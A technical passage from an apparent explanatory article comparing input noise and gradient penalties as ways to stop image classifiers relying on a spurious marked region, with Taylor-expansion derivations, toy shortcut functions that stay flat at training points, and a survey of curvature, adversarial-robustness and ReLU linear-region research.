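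Adding noise therefore encourages upward curvature at $s=+1$ and downward curvature at $s=-1$. If the output and slope at both points stay fixed, curvature of the right sign lowers the noisy loss by an amount proportional to the curvature and raises it by an amount that grows with the curvature's square, so a little of it always lowers the loss overall.

Adding noise to a network's weights produces the same two second-order terms, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights, and the conditions for neglecting the error-weighted term are more precise in this setting. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) proves that this term has no effect in the limit of small $\sigma$ if the second derivatives sum to zero everywhere. The same holds if the loss is strongly convex, like the squared loss but unlike the logistic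 loss, and the model is rich enough to reach the loss's unique minimum exactly.

For region noise, the analogous second condition is that the model fits every training label. In the toy example, only a model that relies on the shortcut can fit them all.

In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) also study derivatives with respect to weights, and they report practical consequences of the error-weighted part of the loss's Hessian. They call this part the nonlinear modeling error and note that researchers commonly neglect it because it vanishes once a model fits its data exactly. In their experiments, it helps explain why gradient penalties are sensitive to the choice of activation function. They also present evidence against the long-held equivalence of weight noise and gradient penalties. Because input noise is a different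 treatment, these results support the concern about curvature but don't measure how large the effect is for a marked region.

### The fourth-order term

When the error and the slope are both zero, every term of order $\sigma^2$ disappears, and the leading cost of noise is of order $\sigma^4$. Let $L$ be the loss as a function of the region. The fourth-order part of its Taylor series is $\tfrac1{24}\sum_{ijkl} L_{ijkl}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k\varepsilon_l$, where the subscripts on $L$ stand for derivatives. The average of the four noise factors is nonzero only when the indices match in pairs. There are three ways to pair them, and each contributes $\sigma^4$, so the sum becomes

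$$
\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^4 L}{\partial r_i^2\,\partial r_j^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 L .
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives over the region, and $\Delta^2$ means applying it twice. For the squared loss, working out the derivatives gives

$$
\sigma^4\Big[\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac14(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2 + g^{\top}\nabla(\mathrm{tr}\,H) + \tfrac14\,e\,\Delta^2 f\Big],
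$$

where $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$. The two squared terms always penalize curvature, while the other two can have either sign.

Rifai and colleagues also carried the expansion to fourth order, but the coefficient in their squared-Hessian term, $\tfrac14\sigma^4\lVert H\rVert_F^2$, is too small. Their derivation uses $\sigma^4$ for the average of $\varepsilon_i^4$, which is $3\sigma^4$ for Gaussian noise. It also keeps only fourth derivatives with respect to a single input, on the grounds that the noise components are independent. Independence removes the terms in which some component appears an odd number of times, but $\varepsilon_i^2\varepsilon_j^2$ still averages to $\sigma^4$ for $i \neq j$.

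The quadratic example confirms the correction. Its exact cost of curvature is $\tfrac34a^2\sigma^4$, which agrees with the corrected formula because $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, while the printed coefficient gives a third of that. The cross terms matter more as the region grows. If the output is $\tfrac12 a\lVert s\rVert^2$ over $D$ pixels, with no error at the training point, the exact cost is $\tfrac14D(D+2)a^2\sigma^4$ and the printed formula gives $\tfrac14Da^2\sigma^4$. For a region of 16 pixels, the exact cost is 18 times larger. (Their argument for penalizing the gradient at noised inputs survives, since that penalty includes the squared Hessian already at order $\sigma^2$.)

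With one region feature and no error, curvature $a$ adds more to the expected loss under noise than slope does once $\tfrac34a^2\sigma^2$ exceeds the squared slope, which happens when the slope changes by slightly more than its own size over a distance of $\sigma$. A gradient penalty that shrinks the slope makes this more likely, so the first-order link between the penalty and added noise can become less accurate during training.

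The higher-order terms seem to have made little difference in ordinary digit recognition. Rifai and colleagues trained networks with smooth activation functions, either adding noise to the whole input or penalizing the whole input gradient. On the MNIST digits, test error was 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with the penalty, and 1.82% with neither. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, it was 4.85% with either treatment and 5.74% with neither. Because the test digits resembled the training digits, these similar results do not show that the two treatments would leave a network equally dependent on a shortcut.

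### A shortcut that is flat at both training values

A model can fit the toy's training data exactly through the shortcut and still have zero slope at every training point. One such function is the cubic

$$
f(s) = \tfrac12(3s - s^3),
$$

which equals $-1$ at $s=-1$ and $+1$ at $s=+1$. Its slope, $\tfrac32(1-s^2)$, is zero at both. Between the two values it climbs by 2, exactly as much as the untreated linear model, so its dependence on the region is complete. The region gradient penalty is zero for any $\lambda$.

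Noise detects the curvature. Around $s=1$ the error is $-\tfrac32\varepsilon^2 - \tfrac12\varepsilon^3$, and by symmetry its square has the same average around $s=-1$:

$$
\tfrac94\cdot 3\sigma^4 + \tfrac14\cdot 15\sigma^6 \;=\; 6.75\,\sigma^4 + 3.75\,\sigma^6 .
$$

The corrected fourth-order formula gives the first part when the second derivative is $\mp3$. The table compares the cubic's total training loss with those of a linear shortcut and the best model that ignores the region.

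| Treatment | cubic shortcut | linear shortcut, $f=s$ | core feature only, $f=0.8c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient penalty with weight $\lambda$ | 0 | $\lambda$ | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| random replacement of $s$ | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

Under the gradient penalty, the cubic has a lower penalized loss than the other two models no matter how large $\lambda$ is. Raising $\lambda$ penalizes the shortcut's slope at the training points more heavily, but a model flexible enough to represent the cubic can flatten the shortcut at those points and still use it. Mild noise has nearly the same weakness, since the cubic has a lower noisy loss than the model that ignores the region up to $\sigma\approx0.4$. A trained network could mix these three fixed functions, but their ordering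 shows which kind of solution each treatment favors.

Random replacement gives a different ranking, with the cubic and linear shortcuts tied at an average squared error of 2. Half of the coin flips leave $s$ unchanged and produce no error. The other half reverse it, which produces an error of 2 and a squared error of 4. The shortcuts tie because replacement uses only their outputs at $-1$ and $+1$, where the two functions agree.

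Also penalizing the second derivative at the training points would give the cubic a nonzero penalty, but not the polynomial $(15s - 10s^3 + 3s^5)/8$, which passes through both training values and has zero first and second derivatives there. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ adds only about 0.0001 to this polynomial's loss. Each further derivative in the penalty excludes only some of the remaining functions. In ReLU networks, the subject of the next section, every derivative can be zero at the training points.

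### Cross-entropy and what the remainder contains

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, and there the error-weighted term doesn't fade relative to the gradient term as the model fits its labels. With two classes, let $f$ be the logit, $p$ the predicted probability of class 1, and $y$ the label, 0 or 1. Small region noise then adds

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2 + (p-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big],
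$$

and for an example of class 1 this equals $\tfrac12\sigma^2(1-p)\big[p\lVert g\rVert^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,H\big]$. As the model becomes confident and correct, the factor $1-p$ shrinks both parts together. At $p=0.99$ the squared gradient has weight 0.0099 and the curvature has weight 0.01. Under the squared loss, by contrast, a perfect fit removes the curvature term and leaves the gradient term at full strength.

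With more classes, the first part becomes $\mathrm{tr}\big(J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})J\big)$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of all the logits with respect to the region. The second part becomes $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of logit $k$.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the first part for networks with Gaussian noise on the input and every hidden layer. In their main theorem, the average effect of the noise is a leading term $R$ plus a remainder. $R$ sums the same trace over the layers, weighted by half of each layer's noise variance, and is never negative for squared loss or cross-entropy. They wanted a term of consistent sign because a regularizer that changes sign from batch to batch gives training no fixed objective.

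The proof by Camuto and colleagues moves the products of the loss's gradient and the network's second derivatives into the remainder. For noise on the input, these products are the error-weighted Hessian term, so the remainder contains a part of order $\sigma^2$, the same order as $R$. Camuto and colleagues define the remainder as whatever $R$ leaves out and prove no bound on it, so the theorem holds however large the remainder is.

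They instead measured it in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer. $R$ exceeded the remainder at all 250 random initializations, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4 and on both an image dataset and a house-price dataset. It also stayed larger over the first 100 training steps, when theory predicts that wide networks are nearly linear and a curvature term should therefore be smallest.

In a second experiment, Camuto and colleagues compared networks trained with $R$ as an explicit penalty to networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. Test loss and the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights stayed nearly the same in both throughout training. This is good evidence that the leading term describes general smoothing. None of these experiments involved a shortcut or checked what happened when part of the input was replaced.

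### Curvature in trained networks

Much of the evidence about the curvature of trained networks comes from research on adversarial examples, mostly from 2018 to 2020. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the classifier fail. The attack that takes the least compute, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that should raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each. If the loss were linear over the allowed distance, FGSM would work as well as PGD.

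In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinarily trained image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing each pixel by at most 4 units out of 255. Accuracy was 38% under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so following only the gradient at the original image left much of the possible damage undone. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD, and the large eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input were considerably smaller.

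Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also bounded the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, treating the loss as quadratic near the image. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise for the prediction to fail. As the gradient tends to zero, the upper and lower bounds both tend to $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which depends only on the curvature for a given $c$. They note that small gradients may therefore give a false sense of robustness.

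Training directly for low curvature tests whether it causes robustness or is a by-product. The CURE regularizer does this by penalizing the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient a short distance away. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, accuracy under PGD attacks with changes of up to 8 units rose from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for full adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

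These experiments measure the curvature of the loss, which differs from the curvature of the model. With two classes and cross-entropy, the loss's Hessian is $p(1-p)\,gg^{\top} + (p-y)H$, where $g$ and $H$ are the logit's gradient and Hessian, so a linear logit with a nonzero slope still produces a curved loss. Reducing loss curvature can therefore partly mean reducing the logit's gradient.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned this overlap to use. They measure how far the loss departs from its tangent within an allowed distance:

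$$
\gamma = \max_{\delta}\,\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big| .
$$

The change in loss for any allowed $\delta$ is then at most $|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$. For the squared loss and cross-entropy, they also show that, up to the error of a quadratic approximation, a small $\gamma$ forces $|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|$ to be small if the model fits reasonably well. The converse fails because a small gradient at $x$ doesn't limit how much the loss bends away from $x$, as the cubic shortcut shows.

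Their measurements of adversarial training show what can happen when the search for damaging changes is too short. Each pixel changed by at most 8 units, and the number of steps refers to the attack used during training.

| Steps | typical $\gamma$ | accuracy on clean images | accuracy under a strong attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
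| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

When the search took only one or two steps, the networks became so jagged around the training images that it no longer found the damaging changes, although they still existed. This was hard to detect from clean accuracy. When Qin and colleagues then penalized $\gamma$ alone, again with a two-step search, accuracy under their strongest attack was 44.5%.

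The failure can be sudden. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a single-step method loses its robustness within one epoch. Starting the step from a random point did not prevent this collapse. It also occurred in a single convolutional layer with a few filters, so it does not require a deep network. Even one filter can make the network highly non-linear locally. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, prevents the collapse by training the network to keep its gradients aligned throughout the allowed neighbourhood. Like the region gradient penalty, it requires differentiating through a gradient.

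This closely parallels the region gradient penalty, since both use the gradient at the data point as a proxy for behaviour over a distance, and the network can satisfy either objective by curving. But an adversary searches for the worst direction, whereas random noise samples all directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues were large, and the second-order effect of noise depends on the trace, where positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. The adversarial results therefore show that networks can curve sharply over very small distances, but not how much region noise would add to their loss.

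Later work deliberately controls curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely mitigate the loss of robustness late in adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes a departure from the tangent, similar to $\gamma$, to counter catastrophic overfitting. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the maximum rate at which a network's gradient can change anywhere, which is the constant $M$ in the earlier bound on the effect of replacing the region. When no layer can stretch distances, this bound on $M$ is a sum of one curvature term per layer, and training can penalize that sum.

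Recent theory suggests that noise and gradient penalties can also differ in what they make a network learn first. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) analyse the weight updates of two-layer networks and find two dominant components. The first follows the model's current errors, and the second follows the direction in which the inputs vary most. Strong input noise suppresses the second component, while a gradient penalty strengthens it and suppresses the first. A large bright patch could plausibly create such a direction of variation. However, their penalty acts on derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights, not the inputs, so the contrast may not hold for a gradient penalty on the spurious region.

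## Networks built from ReLU units

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number $z$, then outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of its output with respect to $z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when $z$ is negative (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into pieces with flat sides, and the network has a constant slope on each. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives explicit formulas for the pieces and their slopes, which also cover convolutional and residual networks with pooling layers.

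The network's slope changes only at the *kinks*, the boundaries where a unit switches on or off, so all of its curvature is there. The region Hessian is zero inside each linear piece and undefined at the kinks.

### The link inside a piece and at a kink

Within one linear piece of the network, noise $\varepsilon$ on the region changes the output by exactly $g^{\top}\varepsilon$, as in a linear model. Under the squared loss, noise that never moves the input out of the piece adds exactly $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to the expected loss. Under cross-entropy, the logits still change linearly, but the loss is a curved function of the logits, so the noise matches the gradient penalty only approximately, even within one piece.

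Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some draws always leave the piece. Take a single region feature with a kink at distance $t$ from the training point, and let the slope change by $\kappa$ there. Beyond the kink, the output departs from the straight line by $\kappa$ times the overshoot. On average the noise therefore shifts the output, relative to the straight line, by

$$
\kappa\,\sigma\left[\phi(t/\sigma) - \frac{t}{\sigma}\,Q(t/\sigma)\right],
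$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $Q$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds its argument. The shift is $0.40\,\kappa\sigma$ for a point right at the kink, $0.083\,\kappa\sigma$ at a distance of one $\sigma$, and $0.0085\,\kappa\sigma$ at two. A kink more than about three standard deviations away has almost no effect unless the change of slope is very large.

The curvature term still has an effect in ReLU networks. The shift, integrated over all positions of the training point on both sides of the kink, is $\tfrac12\kappa\sigma^2$. A smooth bend with the same total change of slope gives the same integral. So if a data set has many points scattered around the kinks, the error-weighted Hessian term reappears on average at order $\sigma^2$, although the Hessian at each point is zero. Computing that term with automatic differentiation to correct the first-order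 link would give zero and miss this effect.

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) shows this kind of error in a different setting. It tests an algorithm that tracks a two-layer network's generalization error during training and needs the activation function's second derivative. The estimates fluctuated widely and drifted away from the theoretical error when ReLU's second derivative was set to zero, but stayed close to it when ReLU's corner was rounded into a short parabola. The experiment concerns changes in the weights, not noise on the input, so it supports the general point about kinks only by analogy.

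### A clipped ramp

In the toy example, where the label always equals $s$ in training, two ReLU units are enough to build a shortcut with no slope or curvature at any training point:

$$
f(s) = 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s+\tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac12)\big] - 1 .
$$

This function is $-1$ up to $s=-\tfrac12$, rises with slope 2 to $+1$ at $s=+\tfrac12$, and stays there. It fits both training values exactly, so flipping $s$ changes its output by 2. All of its derivatives at $s=\pm1$ are zero, so a penalty on derivatives of any order at the training points is zero.

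Noise costs nothing until it reaches the ramp. At $s=+1$ the error is zero for $\varepsilon \ge -\tfrac12$, then grows as $1+2\varepsilon$, and settles at $-2$ once $\varepsilon$ falls below $-\tfrac32$. By symmetry the cost at $s=-1$ is the same, so the expected loss is

$$
\int_{1/2}^{3/2} (2u-1)^2\,p_\sigma(u)\,du \;+\; 4\,Q\!\left(\frac{3}{2\sigma}\right),
$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The table compares the ramp with the linear shortcut, the cubic shortcut $\tfrac12(3s-s^3)$ and the best model that ignores the region.

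| Treatment | clipped ramp | cubic shortcut | linear shortcut | core feature only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient penalty, weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 | $\lambda$ | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | $8\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| noise, $\sigma=1$ | 0.51 | 10.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
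| random replacement of $s$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

The ramp has a lower noisy loss than the model that ignores the region when $\sigma$ is below about 0.67, compared with about 0.4 for the cubic. Even at $\sigma=1$, the ramp's noisy loss is only about half that of the linear shortcut. Under random replacement, its average loss is 2, the same as for the other two shortcuts.

For small $\sigma$, the loss added by noise is roughly proportional to $\sigma^5 e^{-1/(8\sigma^2)}$, which shrinks faster than any power of $\sigma$, so every coefficient of its series in powers of $\sigma$ is zero. Extending the Taylor expansion to fourth order recovered the missing loss for the cubic, but no number of extra terms would recover it for the ramp.

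A common way to handle kinks is to study $f_\sigma$, the average of the network over Gaussian noise, which is smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses $f_\sigma$ to extend a theorem about explanations to ReLU networks, because the theorem requires a continuous gradient. The theorem then holds for $f_\sigma$ at every $\sigma>0$, and a small enough $\sigma$ makes $f_\sigma$ as close to the network as one likes.

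However, a very close approximation is of little use for the ramp. At $s=1$, the slope of $f_\sigma$ is twice the probability that the noisy input lands on the ramp. This slope is 0.31 at $\sigma=0.5$ but only $6\times10^{-7}$ at $\sigma=0.1$.

Rifai and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they noted that penalizing the gradient guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from a training example. They gave the extreme example of a function that is flat at the tip of an infinitely narrow spike. They dismissed that case for neural networks because of "their smooth activation function", but warned that a model with enough capacity could converge towards it. The ramp can be built without a spike from only two ReLU units, whose activation functions are not smooth.

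### The training signal in one hidden layer

The table compares finished functions. Whether a treatment can move a network away from a shortcut also depends on the updates it sends to the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$
f(c,r) = v_0 + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j), \qquad z_j = u_j^{\top}c + w_j^{\top}r + b_j ,
$$

where $c$ is the core features and $r$ the region. The region gradient is the sum of $v_jw_j$ over the units that are active at the training point. For a penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$, the derivatives for each active unit are

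$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial v_j} = 2\lambda\,g^{\top}w_j, \qquad
\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j} = 2\lambda\,v_j\,g, \qquad
\frac{\partial}{\partial b_j} = 0, \qquad
\frac{\partial}{\partial u_j} = 0 .
$$

All four are zero for an inactive unit. The penalty therefore never updates a unit that is inactive on every training image with a patch, even if the unit would respond strongly to different content in the region.

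The bias is what slides a unit's kink back and forth without changing its slope, and it gets no update from the penalty even when the unit is active. Changing $w_j$ also moves the kink, but the update to $w_j$ depends only on the present slopes and takes no account of where the kink is. (If the penalty acts on log-probabilities, as in the version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, the biases and core weights of active units do get an update, because the penalty then depends on the predicted probabilities. The inactive units still get none.)

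The ramp has zero penalty at both training values. At $s=-1$ both units are inactive, and at $s=+1$ both are active but their contributions of $+2$ and $-2$ cancel. Every derivative in the list above is either zero or proportional to $g$, so the penalty leaves the ramp unchanged for any $\lambda$. The squared loss is also zero, so training would stop if it reached the ramp.

The cancellation can be avoided. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) proposes a penalty that sums the squared input weights of each unit in each layer, multiplied by the squared slope of the unit's activation function. At $s=+1$, both of the ramp's units would then contribute a positive amount. But at $s=-1$ they would still contribute nothing, because an inactive ReLU has zero slope. The penalty also applies to all of a unit's inputs, not only to a marked region.

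Another difficulty is that the penalty jumps when a unit switches at a training point. Suppose the bias of the ramp's first unit rises from $\tfrac12$ to just above 1. When it passes 1, the unit becomes active at $s=-1$, and the slope there jumps from 0 to 2, raising the penalty on that example from 0 to $4\lambda$. The penalty's derivative with respect to the bias is zero on both sides of the jump, so the penalty does not affect gradient descent's updates to the bias before the jump. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) argues that such switches are unavoidable along typical training runs, even though the parameter values at which they occur form a set of measure zero.

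Training with region noise updates only units that are active at the noisy input. A unit that is inactive on the clean image therefore receives an update whenever the noise moves the image across the unit's kink and the output there is wrong. In the ramp at $s=-1$, a draw of $\varepsilon$ a little above $\tfrac12$ activates the first unit and pushes the output above the label, and the resulting update lowers the unit's output weight and bias. The noise exceeds $\tfrac12$ in only about one in 3.5 million draws at $\sigma=0.1$, but in 16% of draws at $\sigma=0.5$ and 31% at $\sigma=1$.

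Random replacement moves $s$ to the other training value in half of the draws, so it doesn't depend on an unlikely draw. The ramp's output is wrong by 2 at that value, and both units are active whenever the new value is $+1$.

### How far away the kinks are

For a unit in the first hidden layer, the distance from the present input to the kink, moving only within the region, is

$$
d_j = \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert w_j\rVert} .
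$$

Gaussian region noise changes $z_j$ by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w_j\rVert$, so it switches the unit with probability $Q(d_j/\sigma)$. This probability is 16% for a kink one standard deviation away, 2.3% for two, and about $3\times10^{-7}$ for five. For units in deeper layers, $w_j$ is the region part of the gradient of $z_j$, and the formula holds as long as no earlier unit switches between the original input and the noisy one.

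The published measurements of distance to the nearest kink allow changes to the whole input. They are lower bounds on the distance when only the region changes, because the nearest kink within the region is at least as far away as the nearest kink in any direction. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialized networks the average distance to the nearest kink is at least a constant divided by the number of units, and that the average number of linear pieces along a line grows in proportion to the number of units. Many researchers had expected the number of pieces to grow exponentially with depth, which is possible for specially chosen weights.

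They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits and measured distances from 10,000 points. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with three layers of 64 units. The distance grew early in training and then shrank. Distances from individual points varied by many orders of magnitude. The number of pieces along a line through the origin and a training image stayed close to the number of units.

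Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured the distance from test images to the nearest kink in a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The median was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 images was 0.009. No two test images shared a piece. If the pixel scales are comparable, noise at $\sigma=0.1$, the level that worked best for Rifai and colleagues on digits, is more than a hundred times the median distance. Almost every draw of noise over the whole image would therefore leave the piece, so a link that is exact only inside one piece is of little practical use for such a network.

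Lee and colleagues also report the $\ell_1$ margin, which is the smallest change to any single pixel that reaches a kink. This is closer to the case of a small region. Its median was 0.0053, about nine times the distance when all the pixels can change together. If the region were a single pixel, half of the images would have no kink within 0.0053 of that pixel's current value.

The link can still be accurate with kinks this close. Its accuracy depends on how much the slope changes within the reach of the noise, which the distance to the nearest kink doesn't measure. In a wide network, each unit contributes only a small part of the slope, so crossing one kink may hardly change it, and many small kinks spread along a path act much like a smooth curve. The ramp is the opposite case, with two distant kinks that each change the slope by 2.

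The kinks that matter most for a shortcut may also be much further away than the nearest one. Suppose a network responds to the average shade of the 16-pixel swatch in Decoy MNIST, and its output is flat until that shade changes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the kink by changing all 16 pixels by 0.25 covers a distance of 1. Independent noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on each pixel gives the average shade a standard deviation of only 0.025, so the kink is ten standard deviations away and the noise would cross it about once in $10^{23}$ draws. If all the pixels shared the same noise, it would cross in 0.6% of draws, and replacing the swatch with a random shade would cross it routinely.

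There is some evidence that changes large enough to alter a prediction usually move the input out of its original piece. For each test image, Croce and colleagues tried to prove that the nearest point with a different predicted class lay in the same piece. In ordinarily trained networks, on images of digits, clothing and traffic signs, this worked for at most 1.1% of test images, and for none in the convolutional networks. If so, the slope at the image is a poor basis for predicting when the class will change.

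Training can enlarge the pieces. Croce and colleagues penalized short distances to kinks and to class boundaries, and the proof then succeeded for 99.97% of the traffic signs in a network with one hidden layer. Lee and colleagues used a related penalty on MNIST and raised the median distance to a kink from 0.0006 to 0.009 with no loss of accuracy, or to 0.03 with a loss of one percentage point. The gain was much smaller in an 18-layer residual network on photographs, where the median change in the gradient at random nearby points fell by only 6%. They used this measure because exact distances took too much computation.

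Larger linear pieces make the effect of noise more similar to that of the gradient penalty, because the link between them is exact over a longer distance, but they don't make the network depend less on the spurious region. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has almost no effect on the clipped ramp because the ramp has large pieces around both training values.

Ordinary training may also enlarge pieces if it continues long enough. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of pieces near the training data fell sharply late in training, while robustness to adversarial examples improved. The resulting networks were nearly piecewise constant. The paper replicates similar experiments and proves that the density of kinks near the data bounds how much the network varies over the data distribution.

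A defence against small perturbations needs a network that is nearly constant around each training image. The clipped ramp also has this shape, since it is flat at the data points and rises somewhere between them. These experiments had no marked region and don't show whether the networks relied on a shortcut. The section on models that are flat at every training point covers that question.

### Smooth activation functions

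If kinks interfere with the penalty's training signal, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function should help. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU units, which bend gradually near zero. The swap reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned it for three epochs. They fine-tuned the ReLU version in the same way.

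They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either adversarial training or a penalty on the input gradient. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 4 units out of 255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: under attack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: under attack |
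| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation function raised accuracy under attack by about 23 percentage points for networks trained with the penalty, but by only one or two points for adversarially trained networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the penalty depends on the network's gradient, which is not differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. This is consistent with the jumps and missing updates in the one-layer example.

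The ReLU network lost most of its accuracy on clean images, so it did not fail in the way the clipped ramp does. A network that was sensitive only between the training points would have kept that accuracy. The result is therefore evidence that a strong penalty is hard to optimize with ReLU units, not that ReLU units make this kind of hidden dependence more common.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also used the same penalty strength for all three networks, so a weaker penalty might have suited the ReLU network better. Smooth networks were also hard to optimize, since training collapsed without an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate. Their penalty summed the absolute values of the loss gradient over the whole image, rather than its squares over a marked region.

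With smooth activations, a small gradient at the training images did carry over to nearby inputs. The same penalty on a Swin Transformer, an image model with such activations, gave 77.8% accuracy on clean images and 51.6% under attack, compared with 77.2% and 56.1% for adversarial training. The accuracy gap between the two methods stayed below 10 percentage points for pixel changes of up to 32 out of 255, although the penalty used only gradients at unmodified images. This is good evidence that hidden slopes were not widespread at those distances, but replacing a patch changes many pixels by much more.

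An older remark about ReLU suggests the opposite. In the digit experiments of Rifai and colleagues, networks with rectifying units "seemed to benefit less from the added noise" than from the gradient penalty alone. They report a test error of 4.8% on USPS for these units and call it equal to the best result with smooth units, but their table lists the smooth-unit result as 4.6%. They give no further figures for ReLU. Still, the remark suggests that a moderate penalty can work in a small ReLU network, while the ImageNet experiment used a strong penalty in a deep one.

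Camuto and colleagues also used networks without kinks when they found good agreement between noise and an explicit penalty throughout training. All of their networks used ELU, an activation function whose slope normally changes without a jump, and their theorem assumes infinitely differentiable functions.

More recently, Martnishn compared six regularizers in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks, using either ReLU or one of three smooth activation functions. Penalizing the loss gradient with respect to the whole input gave an average accuracy of 76.36%, against 76.27% with no regularizer. These averages combine all four activation functions, so they don't show whether the penalty works better with smooth ones.

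*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* calls smooth activation functions the norm in modern architectures. Of the image models it tests, two vision transformers use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, and ResNet-101 is piecewise linear. Problems caused by the kinks themselves are therefore less common in new models than in the ResNets that many shortcut experiments use.

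Smooth units can still produce a shortcut that is almost flat at the training points. A GELU unit with large input weights behaves nearly like a ReLU, so

$$
f(s) = \tfrac{2}{10}\big[\mathrm{GELU}(10s+5) - \mathrm{GELU}(10s-5)\big] - 1
$$

is almost the same clipped ramp. Its slope at $s=\pm1$ is about $10^{-5}$ in size, and even at $\lambda=1000$, the value that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used in most of their experiments, the penalty is only about $2\times10^{-7}$. Unlike in the ReLU version, the biases do get an update from the penalty, but it is far too small to matter. Penalizing large weights would push against this solution, since a ramp with smaller input weights has gentler corners and more slope at the training points.

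## Saturated units and saturated outputs

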